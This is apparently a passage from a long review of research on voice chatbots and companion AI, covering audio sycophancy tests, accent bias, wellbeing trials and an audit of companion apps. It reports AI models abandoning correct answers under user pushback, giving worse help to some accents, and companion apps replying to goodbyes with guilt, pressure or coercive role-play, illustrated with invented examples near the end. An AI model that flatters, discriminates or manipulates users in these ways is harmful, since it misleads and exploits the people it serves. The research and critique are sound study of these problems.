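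In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first sycophancy test for models that take in audio. A model answers a question, and the user then asks whether it is sure, rejects the answer or suggests a different one. In another version, the question contains a misleading hint. The full test has 4,319 questions about sounds, speech, music, maths and ethics.

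To compare speech with text, Yao and colleagues gave three models the same maths and ethics questions in both forms, using a synthetic voice for the speech. The table shows how often the models abandoned a right answer and how often they corrected a wrong one:

| Question | User's challenge or hint | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 14% | 31% |
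| Text | Speech | 18% | 24% |
| Speech | Text | 19% | 19% |
| Speech | Speech | 42% | 23% |

On average, the three models abandoned right answers about three times as often when everything was spoken. The average includes one very unstable model, Qwen2-Audio, whose rate rose from 35 to 80 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate also rose, from under 4 to more than 20 percent. All three models are fairly old.

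Sycophancy may not explain all of this. A model that deferred to the user more would also accept more valid corrections, yet the models corrected fewer wrong answers in speech than in text. This may partly be because they failed to keep track of the spoken content. In the main test, which combined spoken questions with written challenges, most changed answers did move towards the one the user had suggested. That suggests deference, but it doesn't show how much deference contributed to the extra changes in all-spoken conversations.

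Recordings of 100 maths problems by three human speakers led to similar conclusions, so the synthetic voice probably did not cause the results. Background noise had no consistent effect, and faster speech made the models only slightly more likely to give in. Yao and colleagues did not test whether a confident or hesitant tone matters, and their short exchanges with fixed answers are unlike conversations with a companion app.

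### Does it matter how the speaker sounds?

The sad users in the *Nature* study wrote that they were sad. In speech, the sadness may be only in the voice. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) cites earlier research that found speech-to-speech models largely "tone-deaf" to emotion and sarcasm. A model that doesn't detect sadness can't become less accurate in response to it, but it can't offer comfort either. A system like Hume's EVI, which gave its language model scores for the speaker's expression, might react more like the text models. None of these studies tested whether a sad voice makes a model more likely to confirm a false belief.

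Automatic grading may not reliably show whether a model's replies suit the speaker's tone. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) gave two Gemini models pairs of conversations in which only the final turn differed in wording, and the right ending depended on where the speaker's emotion had changed. The models were right 52 to 60 percent of the time when they scored one conversation at a time, little better than guessing, and 74 to 86 percent of the time when they compared two. A developer who relies on such a model to score single conversations could easily miss unsuitable replies.

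*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) notes that some tests reward speech models for adapting to a speaker's accent, age or gender as well as emotion. Adapting is reasonable if it means speaking more slowly to someone who is learning the language, but not if it means giving them worse advice. *VIBE* (2026) found accent bias on open-ended tasks, and the bias was greatest when people asked for advice. The same was true when the test was repeated on recordings of 24 other speakers, with an average bias score of 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for reviewing candidates. The problem depends on the model. In *VoiceBBQ* (2025), the speaker's gender and accent changed LLaMA-Omni's answers but hardly affected Qwen2-Audio's.

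*The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) used voice cloning to present the same words in six English accents, with male- and female-sounding voices. Across 2,880 interactions, the three speech models tested gave less helpful answers to Eastern European accents, particularly when the voice sounded female. The answers were still polite, so a user would have little reason to suspect that someone with another accent was getting better help. Human raters noticed the difference more readily than AI judges did.

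## Four weeks with a voice chatbot

Most of the experiments described so far used text, and many lasted for a single conversation. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a longer trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks, some by typing and others by talking to a neutral or an emotionally expressive voice. In March 2025 they reported that voice had benefits that faded with heavy use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has since been revised, and now reports that neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on people's loneliness, social lives, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more were worse off at the end of the trial, but the chatbot may not have been the cause.

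### Three modes and three kinds of conversation

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation, making nine groups of about 109 people each. Some had personal conversations, for example about their memories. Others discussed practical subjects such as finances, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. The researchers told participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

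Both voices came from ChatGPT's Advanced mode, the speech-to-speech system that preceded GPT‑Live. The researchers didn't retrain the model. They used the system prompt to instruct the engaging voice to be lively and emotionally responsive and the neutral voice to be more restrained. Such instructions change what a model says as well as how it sounds, so the trial can't separate the effect of an expressive voice from the effect of expressive wording. The trial can help show what happens when a chatbot speaks expressively, as Hume AI's did. Because the model wasn't retrained, the trial can't show what happens when a chatbot is trained on the emotional reactions in users' voices.

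Participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes, and each person's score is the average of their answers:

| Outcome | What the questions cover | Scale | Average after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Lacking company or feeling left out | 1 to 4 | 2.16 |
| Socialising | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | 3.18 |
| Emotional dependence | Needing the chatbot and being distressed without it | 1 to 5 | 1.42 |
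| Problematic use | Signs of compulsive use, such as failing to cut down | 1 to 5 | 1.21 |

A higher score is better on the socialising measure and worse on the other three. The averages for dependence and problematic use are close to the lowest possible score, so most people had few problems of either kind. But a minority could still have had more serious problems, since the average would be 1.42 if nine people in ten scored 1.2 and the tenth scored 3.4.

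### Longer conversations by voice

People in the text group used the chatbot for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, less than the instructions required. The neutral voice group averaged 5.56 minutes and the engaging voice group 6.16. Because the researchers assigned the modes at random, having voice instead of text probably caused people to use the chatbot longer.

Engagement was 42 percent higher with the engaging voice than with text, partly because listening to a reply takes longer than reading it. A spoken conversation can therefore last longer than a typed one with the same content. Comparing the two voices avoids this problem, and the engaging one added 36 seconds a day, or 11 percent. That is a small difference for one person, but a company would probably be pleased with a similar increase across millions of users.

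The conversation analysis also found that both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across conditions. So the lack of effects on wellbeing isn't simply because the conditions were the same in practice.

### Why the finding about voice changed

In the March report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, voice users seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users. This advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot, especially with the neutral voice.

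That analysis took account of how long each person had used the chatbot. In simplified form, it predicted a person's score after four weeks like this:

$$Y_{\text{end}} = a + b\,Y_{\text{start}} + c\,V + d\,M + e\,(V \times M)$$

Here $Y$ is an outcome such as loneliness, $V$ is 1 for someone in a voice group and 0 for someone in the text group, and $M$ is the person's daily minutes of use. The number $c$ is the apparent effect of voice, and $e$ is how much that effect changes with each additional minute.

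The revised version's main analysis leaves out the minutes. It predicts the final score from the mode and the type of conversation, and adjusts only for the starting score, age and gender:

$$Y_{\text{end}} = a + b\,Y_{\text{start}} + c\,V + (\text{conversation type, age, gender})$$

Adjusting for time spent can make the comparison less fair here, because voice itself led people to talk for longer. Suppose one person in the text group and one in the engaging voice group each use the chatbot for six minutes a day. The text user is unusually keen, at 1.65 minutes above their group's average, while the voice user is about average for theirs. If people who are keen on talking to a chatbot tend to be lonelier, the text user will probably be the lonelier of the two, even if voice has no effect on anyone's loneliness.

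Suppose, with an invented figure, that each minute above a group's average goes with 0.02 points more loneliness, purely because lonely people talk more. An analysis that compares people with equal use would then find an effect of the engaging voice of

$$-0.02 \times (6.16 - 4.35) \approx -0.036$$

points, an apparent benefit that doesn't exist. The error favours voice, which is also the direction of the March finding. This doesn't prove that the error produced the finding, but it is a good reason to prefer the revised analysis, which compares the groups as the researchers randomly assigned them.

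Another weakness in the claim that the benefits faded with heavy use was that it depended on a small number of people, who had chosen how much to use the chatbot. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

In the revised analysis, text users still tended to do slightly worse than voice users on loneliness, dependence and problematic use, but the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest hint of an effect was that people assigned to personal conversations scored 0.09 points lower on emotional dependence (95 percent interval −0.18 to 0.00) and 0.04 points lower on problematic use. This goes against the common worry that talking to a chatbot about one's private life makes people depend on it. But with sixteen comparisons (two of modes and two of conversation types for each of the four outcomes), chance alone would produce about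 one result at the edge of significance.

Both accounts are still in circulation. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a post written jointly with OpenAI, still reports that voice was associated with better wellbeing when people used it briefly and worse outcomes when they used it for long periods every day. The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds* repeats that brief conversations seemed to make people feel better. The trial is no longer a suitable source for that claim. The later version has "Extended" in its title, which is the quickest way to tell the two apart.

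### What the trial could have missed

The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that there was none. The interval for personal conversations extends 0.09 points either side of the estimate, and the comparisons between modes should be about as precise because the groups were about the same size. The trial would almost certainly have detected a mode that raised dependence by half a point on average, but it could easily have missed an increase of 0.05 points.

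An average rise of 0.05 points is small, but it could result from the engaging voice raising dependence by a full point in 5 percent of people and leaving the rest unaffected. With about 327 people in each mode, that would be 16 people. The trial is therefore fairly reassuring about the typical user but much less so about a vulnerable few, who were also the ones at risk in the manipulation experiment described earlier.

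Exposure was also small, since an average of 5.32 minutes a day adds up to about two and a half hours over the month. The sleepless man in the first section would have spent more than a third of that time with a chatbot in one night. Participants also used the chatbot because the study required it, whereas other people may turn to one because they are lonely. The researchers acknowledge that meaningful changes in wellbeing may take longer to appear, that self-reports may be inaccurate, and that all the participants were English speakers in the United States. OpenAI also co-ran this trial of its own product, although the result that attracted the most attention, the link between heavy use and loneliness, was unflattering to the company.

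Within these limits, the trial offers some evidence that an expressive voice is not harmful in itself. People talked a little longer with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, but on average there was no sign that it made them lonelier or more dependent. However, a few minutes of a livelier manner is a mild change. The trials in the next section more directly test chatbots designed to seek a relationship, by varying how strongly they do so.

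### Are heavy users lonelier because of the chatbot?

In the revision, Fang and colleagues still found that people who used the chatbot more tended to finish the month lonelier and more dependent on it, with more problematic use and less socialising. This held across all modes and types of conversation.

Participants chose how much to exceed the minimum, so the link could have arisen in several ways. Long conversations with a chatbot might replace time with friends. People with few friends might have more time and more reason to talk to a chatbot. Or something else, such as losing a job, might lead to both.

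Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start removes only some of the difference between them, because a short questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly. Their lives can also change during the month, and the adjustment can't account for that. If a woman's partner leaves her in the second week, she may talk to the chatbot more and be lonelier at the end, even if the conversations comforted her.

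The random assignment allows a rough check. Voice caused people to use the chatbot for longer, so if longer use caused loneliness, the voice groups should have ended up lonelier than the text group. If voice affects loneliness only by changing how long people talk, the effect of one additional minute a day is

$$\text{effect per minute} = \frac{Y_{\text{voice}} - Y_{\text{text}}}{M_{\text{voice}} - M_{\text{text}}}$$

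where each term is a group average. For the engaging voice, the denominator is 1.81 minutes. The numerator was not significantly different from zero, and if anything the text group did worse. So the random part of the experiment gives no support to the idea that additional minutes cause loneliness or dependence.

The check is weak, though, for two reasons. A voice may comfort people in a way that text doesn't, which could hide harm from the longer conversations. The increase of 1.81 minutes is also very small. Even if the estimated difference in dependence were exactly zero, a margin of 0.09 points would allow for an effect of 0.05 points per minute. For someone who talks for twenty more minutes a day, that could add up to a full point on a five-point scale, assuming the effect grows steadily. The trial therefore can't show whether long daily use is harmful. To find out, researchers would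 need to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, such as five or forty minutes a day.

In the revised analysis, participants who trusted the chatbot more or found it more appealing as a companion were more dependent on it and had more problematic use. The joint post adds that people with a stronger tendency to become attached in relationships were more likely to have negative experiences. These are also correlations, and someone may trust a chatbot because they have come to depend on it.

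A longer study suggests that the influence runs in both directions. The psychologists Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 people for twelve months. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more later on, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Both effects were small and similar in size, as 404 Media reports, and one of the researchers cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral. Because the study tracked which came first, it is better evidence than a single survey, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to use chatbots, so changes in people's lives could still explain part of the pattern.

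### OpenAI's study of heavy voice users

The trial's participants used ChatGPT because researchers had asked them to. OpenAI ran a companion study of people who used it by choice. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode for three months. Heavy users were those among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice-mode messages on any given day.

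To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations instead of people and kept only the labels they assigned. They looked for five broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence, and 20 narrower signs, such as seeking support or using pet names, according to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*. The analysis produced about 36 million labels for some 3 million conversations. The joint post mentions "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which seems to count the labels, and The Decoder reported this as nearly 40 million conversations. The 3 million figure is the right measure of how much conversation the study covered.

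The great majority of conversations showed no sign of empathy, affection or emotional support. Even among heavy users, only a small group devoted a large share of their use to emotional conversation. People in that group were significantly more likely to agree that they thought of ChatGPT as a friend. OpenAI surveyed more than 4,000 users about how they saw the chatbot, and the tenth who used it most reported more signs of dependence.

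At the time of the study, emotional use of ChatGPT's voice mode was rare, and companionship was not its main purpose. That doesn't mean there was little to worry about. If one user in a hundred relies on a chatbot for emotional support, a service with 100 million voice users has a million such people. MIT Media Lab and OpenAI point out that effects on a small group may not be noticeable in averages across the whole platform.

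The Decoder overstates the evidence in its headline, which says that the voice feature "draws" heavy users into emotional bonds. Phang and colleagues chose people who already used voice heavily. People who want a friend may prefer a chatbot they can hear, and heavy users of text may form bonds just as strong. Only random assignment to voice or text can separate the effect of the voice from the preferences of those who choose it, and in the trial, being assigned to voice rather than text made no significant difference to dependence.

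Averaged over messages, text users' conversations contained more emotional signs than voice users' did, and people who typed about personal subjects were the most likely to seek emotional support. Perhaps it is easier to write something painful than to say it aloud, particularly when someone else is in the room. The method may also favour text. If the language models worked from transcripts, they would have missed emotion expressed only in the voice. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what people put into words than of how they felt.

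### Compared with not using a chatbot

According to the March report, participants were on average less lonely at the end of the month than at the beginning. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, though, so the chatbots may not be the reason. Some volunteers may have joined at an unusually lonely time and recovered on their own, and others may have felt better because they were taking part in something. Comparing three kinds of chatbot can't rule out these explanations, or detect a benefit or harm that all three shared.

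Researchers at the University of British Columbia made this kind of comparison, though only in text. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, texting a supportive AI "friend", or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student reported lower loneliness afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

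This is a demanding test for the chatbot in one way, because a fellow student, unlike a chatbot, can become a friend to meet for lunch. But new students are often lonely and have time to talk, so an AI companion ought to help them if it helps anyone. With about 100 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a small benefit. The result is still a reason not to credit the chatbot with the fall in loneliness in the MIT trial, since people there might have improved about as much by keeping a diary.

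A much larger experiment had a less favourable result. CESifo, a research network based in Munich, followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that chatbot conversations may have left people feeling lonelier, even if they felt better about the conversation itself. This is another example of the gap between immediate approval and wellbeing. The finding is about chatbots in general and doesn't establish whether a voice makes the problem better or worse. An experiment this large can also detect very small changes, so the size of the effect matters more than its existence.

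## Trials of chatbots tuned to seek a relationship

The lively voice in the MIT and OpenAI trial was only a mild change of manner. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a much wider range by varying one chatbot's manner from coldly formal to eager for friendship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people at first found the friendlier versions much more engaging than the cold ones, but that most of this difference disappeared within a month. Over the same month, people became sadder about the conversations ending. The chatbot, Llama 3.1, handles only text, so the findings concern typed conversation.

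### One model, five strengths

Relationship-seeking here means acting like a person (through humour, simulated emotion or claims of lived experience) and building a bond, for example by gradually confiding in the user. A system prompt can produce this behaviour, but a user's request can override it. When simulated users asked prompted models to behave differently, for instance to "act more like a tool", their relationship-seeking scores shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

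Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal state instead. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for the next layer to work on. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to that list. If $h$ is the model's state at layer 31 and $v$ is the vector, the later layers receive

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. To find $v$, the researchers had AI models write 15,896 pairs of replies, each with a relationship-seeking reply $y_s$ and a relationship-avoiding reply $y_a$. They left Llama itself unchanged and adjusted only $v$, to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

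$$\log \sigma\!\left(d\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_s \mid h + dv)}{\pi(y_s \mid h)} - d\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_a \mid h + dv)}{\pi(y_a \mid h)}\right)$$

This is a version of direct preference optimisation, the method Kyutai used on Moshi. The number $d$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Training favours a vector that makes the friendly reply more likely when added ($d = +1$) and the cold reply more likely when subtracted ($d = -1$).

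The researchers then set $\lambda$ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that higher settings came across as steadily more relationship-seeking without becoming much less coherent. But raising $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range, also raised the model's sycophancy score from 37 to 89 percent. The friendlier versions in the trial probably flattered people more, so the trial can't separate the appeal of friendliness from the appeal of agreement.

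### Four weeks of conversations

The main trial enrolled about 2,000 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The total of about 100 to 200 minutes is similar to the exposure in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths. They also randomized the topic (personal matters or British policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between them are weaker.

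Participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every Friday. The table compares the friendly versions ($\lambda$ above 0) with the cold ones ($\lambda$ below 0):

| Outcome | Friendly minus cold, average | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 points | Appeal of the friendly versions faded |
| Engaging | +5.4 points | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
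| Helpful | +0.2 points (not significant) | Stable |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 points | Declined |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 points | Rose for everyone, faster with friendly versions |
| Intends to seek AI companionship | +5.8 points | Asked only at the start and end |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Asked only at the start and end |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) | Asked only at the start and end |

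The friendly chatbots' lead in engagement shrank over the month as their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session and those of the cold chatbots rose by 0.19. The cold chatbots' gains accounted for slightly more than half of the change. The friendly chatbots lost only about three points out of 100 and were still ahead at the end.

Sadness also rose with the cold chatbots, by an estimated 1.5 points a week, compared with about 2.4 for the friendly versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access.

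At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took time and earned no extra pay. Forty-four percent did so. The odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation, which implies that about 28 percent of the single-conversation group said goodbye. Overall, the friendly versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Sixteen percent of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions.

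Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at $\lambda = 0.5$, below the strongest setting, perhaps because people find it off-putting when a machine claims too much feeling. Kirk and colleagues also compared Llama with 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking increased over that period, and the median 2025 model was at about 0.27 on the trial's scale. Chatbots therefore seem to be moving towards the strength that produced the most attachment. Developers who only follow user ratings would probably stop near that point.

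Memory made surprisingly little difference, although people clearly noticed it. Even without memory, the friendly versions seemed more personalised than the cold ones. The friendly versions also moved people 14 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and made them slightly more inclined, by 5 points, to believe that AI systems are actually conscious.

### No lasting benefit to health

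The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into a measure of emotional health. Their measure of social health covered loneliness and contact with others. A friendly manner had no clear average effect on either measure. The 95 percent intervals were −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and −0.02 to 0.10 for social health, so a large average benefit or harm is unlikely.

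The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group seemed to gain and the personal group stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that personal conversations did no direct harm but took up time that could have gone to something more useful. This is tentative because people weren't randomly assigned between the studies. The reported numbers also need checking, because the policy group's estimated gain is 0.09 but its interval, which should be roughly centred on that estimate, runs from 0.08 to 0.25.

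People's mood was about 2.5 points higher right after a conversation with the friendly versions than with the cold ones, though this benefit also faded.

### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek it). The two usually go together, but someone may keep scrolling through their phone in bed long after they have stopped enjoying it.

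A gap between wanting and liking is a problem for a developer who optimises for use, because return visits and message counts measure whether people come back, not whether they enjoyed themselves. If wanting rises while liking falls, these measures can improve as the product gets worse for its users. Ratings can mislead too, if they are collected too early. After one conversation, users rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging, nearly three times the difference that remained after twenty conversations.

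The evidence for such a gap is weaker than some summaries suggest. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, claims that people "sought more AI companionship" while enjoying it less. But the trial measured sadness and intentions. It couldn't measure whether people returned by choice, because they were paid to return.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at changes in individual participants. Liking and wanting both rose in 45 percent of participants and both fell in 18 percent. Another 14 percent liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23 percent wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. This classification depends on the direction of each change, not its size, so it can include someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly.

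Personal conversations with a friendly chatbot, the combination closest to a companion app, produced one additional person with this pattern for every 11 people exposed, compared with policy discussions with a cold chatbot. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.70, this implies a rise from about 18 to 27 percent. The increase is a warning sign, but the pattern can't mean much by itself if nearly a fifth of people show it after discussing policy with a cold chatbot.

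The researchers also concede that human relationships can lose their novelty while attachment deepens, and this pattern does not make a long marriage an addiction. A relationship should be judged by whether people get something worthwhile from it. The trial found no lasting gain in a month, but it could have missed a benefit that only lonely people get. Like the MIT and OpenAI trial, it could also have missed a benefit that all the versions shared.

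### Experiments on relief from loneliness

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues make the best experimental case that AI companions help lonely people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports six studies. In the first two, the researchers looked for mentions of loneliness in real conversations with a companion app and in app reviews. The third measured loneliness before and after a single session, and the fourth followed people over a week. In the fifth, the researchers compared a companion they had designed with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simpler chatbot, to test whether feeling heard explained the drop in loneliness.

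Asking people how lonely they are before a conversation may hint that they should feel less lonely afterwards. In the sixth study, the researchers therefore asked only after the conversation, and still found the effect.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. That is a respectable result, especially for someone who is alone and has nobody to talk to at the time.

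It seems to conflict with the University of British Columbia trial, in which texting a fellow student reduced loneliness and texting a chatbot did no better than keeping a journal. According to the review, the students who texted each other had met briefly face to face, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Those differences could explain part of the result.

De Freitas's findings are compatible with the Oxford trial's, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is a month later. That relief has value, but a company shouldn't advertise it as a cure for loneliness.

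In Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), De Freitas also argues that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se", because it can give people security and make them more resilient. He worries more that attachment leaves people exposed to the company's decisions. He and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent when Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and from 20 to 33 percent when ChatGPT moved to GPT‑5. Like the #keep4o posts, these may not represent typical users.

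### The Stanford study of companion users

In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 4 August 2026, Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford looked at 1,131 American adults who already used Character.AI, a companion app for chatting with invented characters, according to El Cronista's *Hablar de los problemas personales con la IA*. The researchers asked them why they used the app, how intensively they used it, how much they confided in it, and how many friends and relatives they had offline.

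An earlier version, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), reports that people who used the app for companionship had lower wellbeing, particularly if they used it intensively. Among these users, those who confided more in the chatbot also had lower wellbeing. People with few offline contacts had lower wellbeing too, and companionship use neither weakened nor strengthened that link, so there was no sign that the chatbot made up for a lack of friends.

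According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), just under 12 percent of users named companionship as their main motive, but half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Users sought emotional or social support in more than 80 percent of the chat logs, which came from the 237 participants, about a fifth of the sample, who agreed to share them. People may therefore drift into a relationship they didn't set out to find, although the participants who shared their logs may differ from the rest.

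PhillyVoice's headline goes further than a correlational study can. Imagine that lonely people score 40 on a wellbeing scale and everyone else scores 70, and that using a chatbot for company adds five points for anyone. If 80 percent of companionship users are lonely, compared with 20 percent of other users, the averages are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{companionship users:} \quad & 0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 70 + 5 = 51 \\
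\text{other users:} \quad & 0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 70 = 64
\end{aligned}
$$

Companionship users score 13 points lower even though the chatbot helped every one of them.

A correlational study can still show who uses companions and how those people are doing. This helps a developer decide when to suggest other support, and it refutes any claim that companionship users are generally thriving. It can't show how they would be doing without the chatbot. Jenny.gr's *Οι άνθρωποι που χρησιμοποιούν την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη για συντροφιά, έχουν επιπτώσεις* (2026) reports Zhang's view that AI may not be the cause of people's problems but may not make people happier either. The earlier version also reports that more intensive use in general went with higher wellbeing, but that correlation alone doesn't show that everyone should use Character.AI more.

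Some of the same researchers have since tested cause and effect in an experiment, though not for companions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly, and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. Those who took the longer break also spent more time with others, partly because they asked people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

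More than 84 percent of participants used AI most often for productivity, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a lonely person gave up a companion chatbot. It does suggest that a chatbot can displace human contact even when it doesn't act like a friend. However, participants knew they were giving something up, and some may have made a special effort to see people.

### Is it addiction?

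*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), presented at the computing conference CHI, treats heavy chatbot use as a new behavioural addiction. Its first author is Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, according to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). The researchers analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments from 14 forums. The "genie" in the title refers to the chatbot's ability to grant almost any wish with very little effort from the user.

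The three types are escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people can't stop asking questions. Only companionship depends on a bond with the chatbot, so making chatbots less friendly might do little to help people with the other two problems.

Users said that chatbots dominated their thoughts and that they had tried and failed to quit, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. The Brighter Side of News' *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* adds that some reported strain on their work and relationships, and anxiety when they tried to stop. These accounts are self-reported, and the researchers searched for posts about this problem, so the posts can't show how common it is. The researchers also acknowledge that chatbot addiction is not a clinical diagnosis.

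A more sceptical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues, examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that they did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, according to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. The review is not exhaustive. The records of its original search no longer exist, and it covers work only up to 2025, so it excludes the Reddit analysis.

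The disagreement is largely about definitions. In classic attachment theory, people want to stay close to the person they are attached to, turn to them in distress, use them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffer when separated. The Oxford trial measured sadness at separation directly and asked whether people wanted to discuss their problems with the chatbot. It didn't test whether the chatbot served as a secure base, so it measured only part of what the theory means by attachment.

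Problematic use, in the stricter sense, means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing it despite real harm. Some of the Reddit users seem to meet that description, but a person who only relies on a chatbot for reassurance does not. Kirk and colleagues also note that a larger dose of an addictive substance typically strengthens dependence, whereas their most relationship-seeking chatbot produced less attachment than the moderate one.

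Strict definitions protect people from having an ordinary habit treated as an illness, but they could also delay help for someone who has tried and failed to stop. Clinicians could interview heavy users repeatedly over several months to check whether they had lost control of their use, what harm it had done, and whether another condition, such as depression, better explained it.

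## Companion apps when the user says goodbye

People who want to spend less time with a companion app may have to resist the chatbot's replies as well as their own habits. Julian De Freitas, whose experiments found that companions relieve loneliness, studied these replies with colleagues at Harvard Business School. They had a simulated user say goodbye to six companion apps 1,200 times. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that five of the six often replied with guilt, pressure or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In follow-up experiments, such replies kept people in a conversation longer. The audit and the experiments all used text.

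Engagement is easier to interpret after a goodbye, because any time a user spends chatting after "I'm off to bed" goes against what they just said they wanted. In an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas gives this as his reason for studying goodbyes. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, and goodbyes were more common after long conversations. Tactics that rely on replying to a goodbye can't affect users who simply close the app.

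### The audit

GPT‑4o played the user in 200 conversations with each app. After four exchanges the researchers sent an ordinary goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. No real user wrote these goodbyes, although the paper's summary calls them "real farewells". Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics and agreed almost every time.

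PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59 percent of its replies, Talkie in 57 percent, Replika in 31 percent, Character.ai in 26.5 percent and Chai in 13.5 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellbeing, used none. The average for the first five is 37.4 percent, or 374 replies in 1,000. (The paper's closing discussion says "nearly half", which its own results don't support.) The examples in this table are invented:

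| Tactic | Example | Replies per 1,000 goodbyes, five apps |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "So soon? We'd only just got to the good part." | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | "I'll sit here in the dark until you come back." | 79 |
| Pressure to respond | "Why are you going? Answer me first." | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | "Fine, but you'll never guess what I noticed about you." | 58 |
| Coercive restraint | He locks the door. "You leave when I say so." | 50 |
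| Ignoring the goodbye | "Anyway, what's your favourite film?" | 12 |

Some replies used more than one tactic, so the numbers add up to more than 374.

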